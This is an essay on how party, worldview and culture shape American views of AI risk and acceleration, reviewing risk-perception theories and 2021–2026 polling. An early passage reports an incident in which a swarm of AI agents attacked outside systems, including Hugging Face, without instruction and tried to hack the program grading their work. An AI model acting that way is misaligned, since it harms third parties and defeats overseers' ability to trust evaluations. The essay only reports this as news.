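# How cultural and political identity shapes positions on AI risk and acceleration

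## The dispute over AI risk and acceleration, and who takes part in it

Companies, governments, researchers and voters disagree about how dangerous advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is and how fast to develop it. The gravest danger in dispute is existential risk, the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. Acceleration is the position that companies should develop AI as fast as possible, with few restrictions. A person's position depends partly on arguments about the technology and partly, it seems, on how they vote, what they believe, where they live and what work they do.

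The dispute was mostly among specialists until the chatbot ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Within four years, models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, notes Dario Amodei, who runs one of them, Anthropic, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. AI has also begun to help build its own successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, and Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) says that progress sped up drastically in the summer of 2026. The same essay describes an incident at Anthropic's rival OpenAI. A swarm of its agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked outside systems without being asked to, including the software platform Hugging Face, and tried to hack the program grading their work. OpenAI then paused its largest planned training run of one kind, according to The Indian Express'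 *The AI safety debate*. In September Amodei called for a slower pace, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman agreed, and President Trump refused. As of December 2026, the argument about speed bears on training runs and bills that are in progress.

### What people disagree about

Newspapers often sort the participants into two sides with a cautious middle, as The Standard's *Doomers and boosters* does. The Indian Express more accurately treats the argument as several overlapping questions. People disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. Elon Musk puts the chance that AI turns out badly at between 10% and 20%, according to The New York Times' *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington*, while Trump has called fears of an AI takeover a "hoax". People also disagree about how large the benefits are. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten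 years. The investor Marc Andreessen, quoted in Vox's *Four different ways of understanding AI*, calls developing AI a "moral obligation".

Vox points to a more basic disagreement about whether AI is a big deal at all. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* describes left-wing writers who regard language models as machines for guessing the next word; the novelist Cory Doctorow's phrase is "spicy autocomplete machine". Someone with this view has little reason to worry about extinction but may still want the whole industry shut down for other reasons.

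People also disagree about how fast AI should be developed and who should decide. Proposals on pace range from an indefinite international moratorium to no restraint at all. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but he objects to letting the AI industry, and Amodei in particular, set the pace. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, by contrast, thinks the real danger is a few companies controlling AI, and that broad access is the safeguard.

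Answering one of these questions does not settle the others, as Amodei's views show most clearly. He endorsed a 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, as Justen records in *A guide to the AI tribes*. Yet Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable", in part because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He is chiefly concerned about China. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports his condition that no slowdown may let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies. He also expects great benefits from AI and thinks careful developers can make the risks very small, but someone much more pessimistic could still accept his argument about China.

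David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher in Montreal, also takes extinction seriously, and wants an immediate and indefinite international moratorium. A survey only about extinction would group him with Amodei, while one only about a pause would group Amodei with people who think the danger is imaginary.

### The main camps

*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) sorts the American participants into six camps. These camps consist of executives, campaigners, politicians and researchers, several of whom put money into the 2026 elections. A voter may well belong to none of the camps.

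AI safety advocates think advanced AI could be catastrophic and that nobody yet knows how to control systems more capable than people. They want binding rules on the leading companies now, and want both parties to champion AI safety. They range from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who would shut development down, to people who hope a cautious company at the forefront can lead the others to adopt better practices.

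AI ethics critics focus on harms that people already suffer, such as biased facial recognition and hiring software, mass surveillance, the exploitation of workers, and the environmental damage caused by data centres. Some of them argue that talk of a hypothetical superintelligence (AI that surpasses humans in every field) draws attention away from these harms and the firms responsible. One well-known critic is Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who left Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the flaws of language models.

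Accelerationists argue that delaying better AI harms people by postponing the cures and prosperity it could bring. The technology right, which includes Andreessen and Trump's adviser David Sacks, shares that optimism and also argues that regulation protects big incumbents from small rivals and helps China to win. It therefore favours pre-emption, a US federal law that would stop states from making their own AI rules.

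Left-wing populists focus on who has power. According to the earlier edition of Gage's *The AI Factions*, they think most people are open to the technology itself but object to the oligarchy, corruption and climate damage that come with it. Senator Bernie Sanders, their most prominent figure, wants a halt to new data centres, a one-time 50 percent tax on leading AI firms to fill a public wealth fund, and a permanent ban on superintelligence.

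Right-wing populists see AI as a threat to the order they want to conserve. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* describes them as more religious than other conservatives, often steeped in Christian social thought, and worried about displaced workers, children, local communities and the power of an unaccountable elite. Many remember what the loss of factories did to American towns and expect AI to do similar damage. They include Senator Josh Hawley and their best-known broadcaster, Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist.

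In Gage's guide, pragmatists work on the text of bills rather than on campaigns. The New York Times describes a similar middle group that wants guardrails but not a halt to development. It includes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who has called for "smart regulation", in this group. Two Princeton computer scientists, Narayanan and Kapoor, make a more theoretical case for moderation in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to matter as much as electricity did, but over decades, and they would rather make society resilient than take drastic measures against a superintelligence. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan insisted to Yascha Mounk that this view is not scepticism about AI.

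Camps can agree on a demand but on little else. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) covers a September 2026 conference in Washington where Sanders and Bannon both called for tight restrictions on AI. Sanders wanted a treaty with China to avoid an arms race, while Bannon wanted to cut China off from American AI.

### How far to trust the map

Gage's map of six camps describes the American dispute. The disagreement over pre-emption is about American federalism, and the coalition around Trump shaped two of the camps. A researcher might not find the same six in Brussels, Delhi or Beijing.

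The guide also comes from a participant in the dispute. Gage directs the Higher Ground Institute, which describes its work as helping "progressive organizations" use new technologies. This may have affected how the guide treats the left. Its earlier edition describes left-wing populists as the only group that defines itself by the question of power. But The American Conservative attributes almost the same complaint to right-wing populists, down to Bannon's word for it, "technofeudalism".

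Other writers who classify the camps have their own affiliations and divide them differently. Justen discloses that his employer receives money from Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI safety work. He leaves Narayanan and Kapoor's view off his list of camps because no community has formed around it. Texas Public Radio separates safety advocates from effective altruists, whose movement tries to do the most good through evidence and reasoning and funds much safety research. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* uses only three groups. The boundaries between camps are therefore partly subjective. The split on the right between technologists and populists seems better established, since a progressive strategist, a conservative magazine, a safety-funded writer and a public radio station all report it.

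The camps also use the same words to mean different things, which complicates polling about AI. "Safety" means preventing extinction to one camp, preventing discrimination to another and protecting children to a third, according to Gage, and the technology right sees it as a plan to capture the regulators. Safety advocates used "superintelligence" for a dangerous threshold in the future, but an opinion article at TPM, an American political news site, points out that Trump's executive order of September 2026 applies "Super Intelligence" to existing technologies. The article argues that this changes the question from whether to build it to how to win.

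### Identity, worldview and the gap between parties

A camp is a set of opinions about AI, while an identity is membership of a group that a person regards as part of who they are, such as a party, religion, nation or profession. A camp can become an identity for the people most involved in it. Justen calls the camps "tribes" for this reason, since they have their own friendships and status hierarchies. He adds that opinions vary considerably within each tribe, so knowing someone's tribe is not enough to know what they believe. For most people, the identities that might shape their views on AI are much older than the dispute about it.

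A worldview is a stable preference about how society should be organised, such as how equal or individualist it should be. Worldview often aligns with party support, but a voter can want a more equal society and support no party, or support a party out of family habit while disliking much of its programme.

The partisan gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the shares of two parties' supporters who give the same answer to a question. Polarization is the growth of a gap between groups over time. Suppose 50 percent of Republicans and 60 percent of Democrats say that AI worries them, a partisan gap of 10 points. If the figures a year later are 65 and 75 percent, concern has risen by 15 points in both parties, but the gap is still 10 points, so they have not polarized. If the figures are instead 45 and 70 percent, the gap has grown to 25 points and the parties have polarized, though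 average concern has hardly changed.

One would not necessarily expect AI to produce a large partisan gap. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) found centrist Democrats at odds with progressives over data centres, conservative Tea Party activists at odds with the White House, and libertarians allied with progressives against surveillance. Voters who look to their party for guidance therefore hear more than one position on AI.

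### Predicting, causing and distorting

The statement that identity "shapes" what people think about AI can mean at least three things, and they need different evidence. Suppose that American Catholics turn out to worry more about AI than other Americans do. (The example is invented, though Pope Leo XIV did publish an encyclical in 2026 that warns of AI's dangers.)

The weakest claim is that identity predicts a position, so that knowing someone is Catholic helps in guessing what they think. A good survey can establish this if it has a representative sample and a question that members of different groups understand in the same way. Ideally, a second sample would show the same pattern. The survey doesn't have to explain the pattern, and the prediction doesn't have to be strong. A difference of three points is enough if it is real.

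The survey cannot show that identity causes the position, meaning that these people would think differently if they were not Catholic, or if being Catholic meant less to them. Catholics might differ from other Americans in age, schooling or occupation, and one of those differences might explain their views instead. With political parties, the causation can also run the other way, because a person who distrusts technology companies may choose a party for that reason. Researchers can adjust only for the differences they have measured.

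Experiments give better evidence. A researcher could show the same warning about AI to two randomly chosen groups of Catholics, with the Pope's name on it for only one group, and compare their answers. Researchers can't assign religion at random, so this tests the effect of a religious leader's endorsement, which is narrower than the effect of being Catholic. Interviewing the same people before and after a leader takes a stand is also useful if a comparison group shows how their views would have changed anyway.

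The claim that identity distorts a position is the hardest to support, because it requires showing that belonging to the group makes people handle the evidence worse, not just that it changes their views. Catholics who grow more worried after reading the Pope may have found a good argument there, or may reasonably trust someone who has thought about the matter for longer than they have. To show distortion, a researcher needs a standard of good reasoning. One method is to give people studies of identical quality with opposite conclusions and see whether they find fault only with the unwelcome one. Even if they do, this may not be distortion, since someone with solid earlier reasons to expect one answer is entitled to look harder at a study that contradicts it. Another method is to compare forecasts with what later happened. This works for predictions about jobs or test scores but is of little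 use for extinction, because nobody would be left to check the forecasts if it happened.

Such tests cannot settle every part of the dispute. There is a true answer to how likely a catastrophe is, even if nobody knows it. But whether Congress, the companies or an international body should set the pace of AI development depends largely on what people value. If a Catholic upbringing and a libertarian upbringing lead two people to different answers, identity has caused their disagreement, but neither has made a mistake.

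## Theories of how identity shapes beliefs about risk

Scholars were trying to explain why groups fear different things long before AI became a political issue. They studied mostly nuclear power, pollution, guns and wars, so applying their theories to AI takes some guesswork. The theories differ mainly on whether beliefs about danger come from a person's idea of a good society, from a party leader, from features of the hazard itself, or from a national idea of progress.

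### Grid, group and the choice of dangers

In *Risk and Culture* (1982), Douglas, an anthropologist, and Wildavsky, a political scientist, argue that people worry about some dangers and ignore others because they notice dangers when doing so helps to preserve their way of life. One of their examples, as retold in a New York Review of Books review, is a people in Zaire who suffered from fever, leprosy, ulcers and parasites but singled out only barrenness, bronchitis and lightning for worry and action. Americans were selective too, taking up pollution as a popular cause after 1965 although it had often been worse before.

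Douglas sorted ways of life along two dimensions, which the Yale law professor Dan Kahan describes in *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*. "Group" is how much people depend on one another and act together rather than compete and fend for themselves. "Grid" is how much rank and category (sex, age, office, descent) determine what a person may do. Each can be high or low, which gives four ways of life.

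Individualists have weak group and low grid. They live by bargaining and competition, and they fear whatever threatens the market. They tend to dismiss warnings about technology, because believing them would justify restrictions on commerce. Hierarchists have strong group and high grid. They fear crime, dissent and foreign enemies, and they take claims of environmental danger as accusations against the people in charge. Egalitarians have strong group and low grid. They regard industry as a source of injustice and readily believe that it is poisoning everyone. Fatalists have weak group and high grid. They live under rules they did not make and have no group to back them. They think precautions are futile, so they do not act on warnings of danger.

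Blame links a way of life to what its members fear. If people believe that some conduct harms everybody, they will want to restrict it and punish those who engage in it. A way of life therefore grows stronger when its members see rule-breakers as dangerous, and weaker when its own typical behaviour looks dangerous. The book applies this to campaign groups. A voluntary group without ranks cannot order anyone to stay and is always liable to split, but a shared belief in a corrupt outside world and a vast, irreversible threat gives members a reason to remain. The Sierra Club was a fairly hierarchical conservation society. When its old members voted down rapid expansion, its leader left and founded Friends of the Earth, an officially egalitarian group that took up the fight against pollution.

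Many social scientists distrust explaining a belief by its usefulness to a group. Its usefulness does not show how individuals come to hold it, and groups do not have intentions of their own. Douglas and Wildavsky argued against this objection at length, but Kahan prefers to supply a psychological mechanism.

A review in the New York Review of Books raised the simpler objection that some pollution is real. The Hima, cattle-herders in Uganda, wrongly believe that a person who eats vegetables and then drinks milk will harm the cows, but industrial pollutants do make people ill. A defender can reply that the theory is about which dangers people select, and that a selected danger may be real. This seems right, but it leaves open how much of a change in public fear is due to culture and how much to events. The reviewer thought the new arms race explained the fear of nuclear war in 1982 better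 than anthropology could. Someone who grew more worried about AI after a swarm of agents attacked outside systems might likewise say that the attack explains their worry better than culture does.

### Cultural cognition

Kahan's theory, cultural cognition, is that people judge risks in ways that fit their group's worldview. He developed it partly to fix a problem with how earlier research measured worldviews. Karl Dake, a student of Wildavsky's, had written a separate survey scale for each way of life, so the same person could score high as both a hierarchist and an egalitarian. Douglas and Wildavsky's theory makes no clear prediction about such a person.

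Kahan uses two continuous scales instead. The hierarchy-egalitarianism scale represents grid, and respondents rate their agreement with statements such as "We have gone too far in pushing equal rights in this country." The individualism-communitarianism scale represents group, with items on whether government interferes too much or should make sure that everyone's basic needs are met. Each respondent's two scores give a position on the map. A hierarchical individualist scores towards hierarchy and individualism, and an egalitarian communitarian is at the opposite corner. The short versions have six items each, and answers within each scale correlate well, with reliabilities of 0.84 for hierarchy and 0.76 for individualism (the maximum is 1).

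The mechanism is identity-protective cognition, the tendency to handle evidence in ways that preserve beliefs that mark loyalty to one's group. People get status, self-esteem and practical help from the groups they identify with. Holding a belief the group rejects puts these at risk, so people lean towards the group's view without noticing it. They find fault with unwelcome evidence, remember the experts who agreed with them, and trust speakers who seem to share their values. Two groups can read the same material and end up further apart on the facts, as Kahan's team reported for nanotechnology and a vaccine.

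One of the team's experiments resembles the AI case because it tested whom people accept as an expert. Subjects had to advise a friend on whether a book's author was knowledgeable and trustworthy about climate change, nuclear power or concealed handguns. His credentials were always excellent, including a doctorate from one elite university, a post at another and membership of the National Academy of Sciences. Some subjects read an excerpt in which he argued that the risk was high, and others read one in which he argued that it was low. Subjects were much more likely to consider him an expert when his conclusion suited their worldview.

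Kahan thinks the strongest evidence comes from the "white male effect", white American men's tendency to rate many risks lower than women and minorities do. If people judge risks in ways that protect their standing, the effect should be concentrated among men whose standing depends on the activity under attack. In a survey of 1,800 US residents, the racial difference over environmental risks disappeared once the researchers accounted for worldviews, and the gender difference was due to the extreme scepticism of hierarchical white men. However, the survey doesn't establish what caused these patterns.

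Kahan departs from Douglas and Wildavsky in several ways besides the mechanism. He drops the fatalists, saying he never understood why weak group and high grid should produce them. In their place he puts the "Marlboro Man", a rancher who resents government but runs his ranch and family as strict hierarchies. Kahan also treats a worldview as belonging to a person. Steve Rayner, another cultural theorist, thought it belonged to institutions, so that people change their outlook as they move between places such as the office and the university. On Rayner's view, an AI engineer might dismiss a danger at work and fear it at home. Kahan doubted Rayner's view but knew of nobody who had tested it. He also believes that better communication can reduce cultural conflict over risk, which Douglas and Wildavsky thought was permanent.

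Douglas complained that the new scales felt distinctly American. Kahan more or less agrees, and expects they would perform poorly if researchers only translated them for Swedes or Brazilians. He argues that the underlying dispositions may exist elsewhere, but researchers must find questions suited to each place to detect them.

If people resist facts that threaten their identity, telling them what scientists agree on should do little to change their views. In one experiment, Sander van der Linden and colleagues reported that such a message raised belief in climate change and, through that belief, support for action. Kahan reanalysed the data and found no significant difference between people who had read the message and a control group. In *Gateway illusion or cultural cognition confusion?*, van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach answered that the message had directly changed key beliefs,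 and supported this with a large replication. They describe the effect on support for action as indirect, so a reader can accept their result and still think that identity limits how much facts change people's positions.

### Elite cues

An elite cue is a signal from a party leader or other trusted figure that shows supporters what people like them think. The best-known theory of how these cues work is the Receive-Accept-Sample model, which the political scientist John Zaller set out in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992).

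People receive messages from politicians and the media, and accept or reject each one. Those who follow politics closely receive more of them. People can reject a message for coming from the other side only if they know enough to recognise its source, so the least informed accept almost anything that reaches them. When a pollster calls, people answer from whichever accepted ideas are at the top of their minds. The premise, as the Social Science Research Council puts it, is that people rarely have fixed attitudes on specific issues and make up their answers as they go. If L liberal and C conservative ideas come to mind, the chance of a liberal answer is L/(L + C). Someone who can think of three reasons to regulate AI and one reason not to would favour regulation three times out of four. A leader's speech changes these odds by changing the mix of ideas that come to mind.

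*What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (Zaller, 2012) compares Democrats' and Republicans' concern about the budget deficit under presidents of each party. In December 2007, when the Republican George W. Bush was running a deficit, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to call it a very important problem. In December 2011, when the Democrat Barack Obama was running one, Republicans were more likely to say so. The gap was widest among the best-informed voters in both years. A stable view of society seems unlikely to have produced both results.

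Studies that follow the same people over time give more direct evidence. When New Zealand debated a new flag, 30.5% of National Party voters and 27.5% of Labour voters moved from the opinion they had given in 2013 towards their leader's position, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Voters’ Preexisting Opinions Shift to Align with Political Party Positions*. *How Political Parties Shape Public Opinion in the Real World* (2021), a Danish study, is a harder test because it dealt with welfare policies that affected citizens directly, while a flag may not matter much to most people. The researchers interviewed people in five waves around two occasions when a party suddenly reversed its position, and found that citizens' opinions changed.

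The usual objection is that leaders cannot change people's minds about issues they care about. Kevin Mullinix's survey research, described in LSE's *Political parties shape public opinion, but their influence is limited* (2017), found that parties had more influence when they were highly polarized, but that their influence was limited when an issue was personally important. Zaller concedes that after the American parties took opposite sides on abortion, some voters who cared about it changed parties rather than their opinion. He also cites Gabriel Lenz's research showing that people repeat a leader's view in surveys but give it little weight when they vote. Leaders also often choose their position by guessing what voters will punish. President Kennedy privately thought the war in Vietnam was hopeless, but he believed he would not be re-elected if he lost the country to communism.

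Zaller responds with a narrower claim, that voters join a party for the few issues that matter most to them and then take its line on the others. AI is probably still one of those other issues for most people, which would give party leaders a lot of influence over their views. Leaders may have less influence over an illustrator who has lost work to an image generator.

### Dread, unfamiliarity and trust

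The psychometric approach, which the psychologist Paul Slovic pioneered, starts with the qualities of the hazard. *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, an early paper in this tradition, describes industrialists and regulators who could not understand why the public opposed technologies they considered safe. Slovic and others asked people to rate many hazards for riskiness and for qualities such as how much dread they arouse, how familiar they are and whether people choose to be exposed to them. People tend to rate hazards as riskier when they arouse dread or seem new and poorly understood. Trust also matters, because hardly anyone can inspect a reactor and most people have to rely on those who run it.

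On this account, people of every party might fear extinction from AI because it would be dreadful, unfamiliar and involuntary. Identity would affect that fear mainly through trust, for instance if one party's supporters had more confidence in technology companies.

The approach is better at explaining why people fear nuclear waste more than bicycles than why two neighbours disagree about nuclear waste. Researchers often work with average ratings, which hide disagreement. If half the public rates a hazard at 9 and the other half at 3, the average is 6. Times Higher Education's *Signed-up members of the at-risk register* reports that the model explains only about 20 percent of the variance between individual people's ratings. It adds that neither newness nor dread is the most important quality, and that people oppose nuclear waste sites mostly because the hazard seems "unnatural".

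Douglas made a related complaint, that Slovic's work ignored political conflict, and Slovic in effect responded by joining Kahan's team. Psychologists knew that memorable disasters make a risk seem larger, but this does not explain why people draw different lessons from the same disaster. After a school shooting, some Americans conclude that guns are more dangerous than they had thought, while others conclude that it is dangerous to stop law-abiding citizens from carrying them. Kahan suggests that worldview affects which events people remember and what they take them to show. If he is right, the psychological and cultural approaches complement each other more than their history suggests.

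### National pictures of the future

In a 2009 comparison of nuclear power in the United States and South Korea, Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim, scholars of science and society, introduced the idea of sociotechnical imaginaries, a nation's shared pictures of a desirable technological future. They argued that the American state presented itself as the responsible regulator that would contain a dangerous technology, while South Korea's leaders presented nuclear power as a means of national development. Governments write such a picture into laws, budgets and agencies, and in time citizens and officials take it for granted. The same warning about AI might then seem prudent in one country but an obstacle to catching up in another.

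A single national picture cannot explain why people within a country disagree. The explanation is also circular if a researcher infers the picture from a country's policies and then uses it to explain those policies. In later work, Jasanoff and Kim allowed several imaginaries to compete within one society, and allowed companies and social movements to have their own. This change lets the theory account for disagreement within a country but makes it harder to refute. The theory seems most useful for explaining differences between countries that persist when governments change.

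### How much worldviews explain

The most damaging objection to both versions of cultural theory is that worldviews hardly predict what people fear. Sjöberg (1998), in *World Views, Political Attitudes and Risk Perception*, gave Dake's original worldview questions to 141 members of a church organisation in Fresno, California. Their answers explained on average 9.3% of the variance in concern about 36 social problems, and only 3.4% of the variance in ratings of 51 technological and environmental risks. The answers best predicted concern about subjects such as poverty and racial injustice, which is awkward for a theory that people mostly use to explain fear of technology.

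Sjöberg also found that the worldview scales overlapped with political attitudes. Measures of political attitude did slightly worse, at 7.1% and 2.7%, but they worked well or poorly on almost the same problems as the worldview scales. He concluded that the worldview scales were a variation on familiar political themes and that cultural theory "simply is wrong".

Larger samples have given results broadly similar to those from the Fresno church group, which was a small and unusual sample. *Cultural worldviews and environmental risk perceptions*, a meta-analysis of 15,660 respondents, reports a correlation of 0.25 between egalitarianism and perceived environmental risk. The correlations for hierarchy and individualism were −0.18 and −0.17, and fatalism had no significant relationship with perceived risk. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance explained, about 6% for egalitarianism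 and 3% each for hierarchy and individualism.

These numbers are small, though perhaps not as small as Sjöberg suggests. With a correlation of 0.25, people one standard deviation above average in egalitarianism will tend to be a quarter of a standard deviation more concerned. That difference would be little help in guessing one person's views, but it could show up clearly when a pollster compares groups. The alternatives are not obviously better. Sjöberg's own most successful model explained nearly half the variance in risk ratings, but it relied heavily on how high a person rated all the other risks, which helps predict their answers but does little to explain them.

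Kahan's group answers the charge that its scales overlap with ideology by citing their correlations with conservatism, which are about 0.4 for hierarchy and 0.25 for individualism (Cultural Cognition Project, 2011). The scales therefore clearly measure something besides ideology. A later post by the project describes the average hierarchical individualist as an independent who leans Republican and is only "slightly conservative", and the average egalitarian communitarian as an independent who leans Democratic and is only slightly liberal. According to the post, these two disagree about climate change more than one would expect a conservative Republican and a liberal Democrat to. If so, a poll that records only party will miss much of the division near the political centre.

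Kahan's scales are not clearly better than the traditional ones. *Comparing cultural theory and cultural cognition theory survey measures to each other* (Johnson and Swedlow, 2020) found that the traditional scales explained more variance in judged risk after controlling for demographics, though neither kind was consistently better at predicting the direction of the relationship.

Kahan concedes more in a third post (Cultural Cognition Project, 2011), where he rejects the question of whether culture or ideology is the "real" cause. He argues that worldview, party, religion and region are all imperfect indicators of one underlying disposition, and that researchers should use whichever indicators work best. He therefore calls it "statistically mindless" to separate their independent effects by regression. This view of measurement is reasonable, but it fits badly with his work elsewhere, in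 which he controls for ideology and reports that worldview explains more. It also weakens the theory as an alternative to partisanship. Several items on the individualism scale ask directly about government regulation, so it would be unsurprising if the scale predicted opposition to regulating AI.

### One warning, three listeners

Suppose the head of a leading AI lab says on television that AI could kill everyone and asks Congress for a law to slow it down.

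A hierarchical individualist has two reasons to resist a laboratory head's warning about AI. Accepting the warning would justify government control of a successful industry and imply that the people who built it were reckless. He looks for a flaw and soon settles on the technology right's complaint that regulation protects incumbents. But his conclusion may depend on the proposed remedy. In a climate experiment that Kahan describes, hierarchists and individualists were more willing to believe a panel's findings on global warming when the panel recommended nuclear power than when it recommended stricter pollution controls, although the findings were the same. If the laboratory head had asked for a national programme to build safe AI before China did, the individualist might have found the danger easier to believe.

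An egalitarian communitarian already thinks that companies seeking profit expose everyone else to harm. If someone in the AI industry warns that AI could cause human extinction, she would hear an admission that the industry is dangerous and support a law to restrain it. Douglas and Wildavsky would also expect her to take a threat of global, irreversible damage seriously. But she has no reason to like the speaker, and she may decide that the talk of extinction is a boast about the product or a distraction from surveillance and lost jobs, as some AI ethics critics do. The theory therefore gives better grounds for expecting her to want the industry restrained than for expecting her to believe that AI could cause extinction.

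One theory is that loyal partisans take their views on AI risk from party leaders. A loyal Republican who follows the news would know that Trump has called fears of an AI takeover a hoax, and would agree. If Trump changed his mind, so would this Republican, without having learned anything new about AI. Loyal Democrats would have less guidance because their party's figures disagree. Partisans who pay little attention to politics may never hear what their leaders said, and might answer a pollster based on whatever they last saw about AI, such as a film.

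All of them might also feel some dread, whatever they tell the pollster.

### A prediction that separates the theories

Worldviews are supposed to be stable, so if they explain what people believe about AI, the same kinds of people should be more worried than others year after year, whoever is president. Overall concern could still rise or fall with events, as the psychometric approach predicts. If elite cues explain those beliefs, the partisan gap could close or reverse within a few years of leaders changing position, as it did on the deficit between 2007 and 2011. The supporters who follow politics most closely should change their views the most.

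A reversal would be more informative than a stable gap, because a gap can also persist when leaders keep repeating the same position. Even a reversal would not quite rule out Kahan's theory. He accepts that what a risk means to a group depends on history, so AI could come to stand for national strength instead of big business. But that change should take longer than a leader's change of mind, and it should not depend on who heard the leader speak.

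The cleanest test would record the same people's party, worldview and beliefs about a risk before and after a party leader switches sides on it. If the partisan gap reversed but hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians within each party stayed as far apart as before, worldview would explain some differences in belief that party cannot. If the gap between worldviews vanished or reversed too, the worldview scales had probably been measuring partisanship.

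## What opinion surveys show about party and AI in the United States

Republicans used to be more worried about AI than Democrats, but now they are less worried. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) provides the best record of the change. Pew, a non-partisan polling organisation, has asked Americans six times whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. The table gives the percentage who were more concerned than excited. Each party includes independents who lean towards it.

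| Survey | All adults | Republicans | Democrats | Democrats minus Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37 | 45 | 31 | −14 |
| December 2022 | 38 | 45 | 31 | −14 |
| July–August 2023 | 52 | 59 | 46 | −13 |
| August 2024 | 51 | 55 | 46 | −9 |
| June 2025 | 50 | 50 | 51 | +1 |
| June 2026 | 52 | 49 | 56 | +7 |

In the months after ChatGPT appeared, concern rose by 14 points among Republicans and 15 among Democrats, which left the gap between the parties almost unchanged. After 2023, overall concern stayed between 50 and 52%, but the gap swung by 20 points as Democrats grew more worried and Republicans less.

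The parties were 14 points apart in 2021 and close to agreement in 2025. They have polarized since then, but the gap in 2026 was 7 points, still smaller than in 2021.

Between 2023 and 2026, concern about AI rose from 45 to 63% among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans, while moderates in both parties hardly changed. The wording of the question is unlikely to explain these shifts. Pew Research Center's *Wave 195* (2026) notes that the 2021 version described AI as programs that learn human tasks, but the party figures were identical a year later under the new wording.

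Other questions show the same reversal. In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. By 2026, 68% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats did. For *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked 5,119 adults in February 2026 how confident they were that the government would regulate AI effectively. The share with little or no confidence had fallen from 70% to 61% among Republicans since 2024 and risen from 54% to 74% among Democrats. The parties had been level in 2024 on whether companies would develop AI responsibly, but by 2026, 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans lacked confidence that they would.

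Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) shows the clearest reversal between the parties. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans were confident, while the overall figure was still about 46%.

The partisan gap in fear of catastrophe may also have reversed, though the evidence comes from two pollsters who asked different questions. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of May 2023, 70% of 2020 Trump voters saw AI as a threat to humanity, compared with 60% of Joe Biden's voters, according to Gorge News Center's *Poll shows 61% of Americans say AI is a threat to civilization* (2023). In September 2026, Politico found that 60% of Trump's voters and 70% of Kamala Harris's saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy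 humanity.

The partisan gap in opinion differs between AI companies. In the annual Axios Harris poll, OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026 (Axios, 2026). Anthropic's gap in 2026 was only 1 point. A general Republican liking for AI would have favoured both companies, so people seem to react partly to which political side they associate with a company. Anthropic had angered the Trump administration that year by refusing to lift safeguards against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. But Anthropic is also less familiar to the public, and some respondents may have known little about it. In Gottfried and colleagues' survey, only 6% of Americans said they used its chatbot, Claude, compared with 44% for ChatGPT.

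### Questions about danger and questions about policy

The gap also depends on what pollsters ask. Politico polled Americans on 13–15 September 2026, just after Amodei called for a slowdown. Among both Harris and Trump voters from 2024, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, but 58% of Harris voters wanted to pause development, compared with 44% of Trump voters. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, concluded that Americans largely agree about the threat but are split on how to tackle it.

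The full answers weaken that contrast. The tie at 17% covers only the most extreme option. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), another 26% of Harris voters and 17% of Trump voters saw a "significant" risk, so 43% and 34% chose one of the top two answers. Adding those who saw a moderate risk gives the 10-point gap, not much smaller than the 14-point gap on a pause. In a poll of 2,064 people, the 4-point difference between these gaps could easily be chance.

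In a later poll, conducted in October by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, 40% of Democrats, 34% of independents and 24% of Republicans said the growth of AI carried a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. There was greater agreement about more familiar threats, with majorities in both parties seeing a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems and eliminate many jobs.

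Polls differ on how far apart the parties are on the speed of AI development. In a late-September poll by AP-NORC (the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago), 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast (Pointer, 2026). Less than four months earlier, YouGov (2026) had found a gap of only 5 points on nearly the same question, with 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans saying "too quickly". Trump rejected a slowdown between the two polls, which could have moved Republicans. But the pollsters also recruit respondents differently, so the change may not be real.

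Majorities of both parties favour more regulation of AI, but support is much higher among Democrats. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 5 October, reported in CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*, 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported stricter rules. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey from the summer, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

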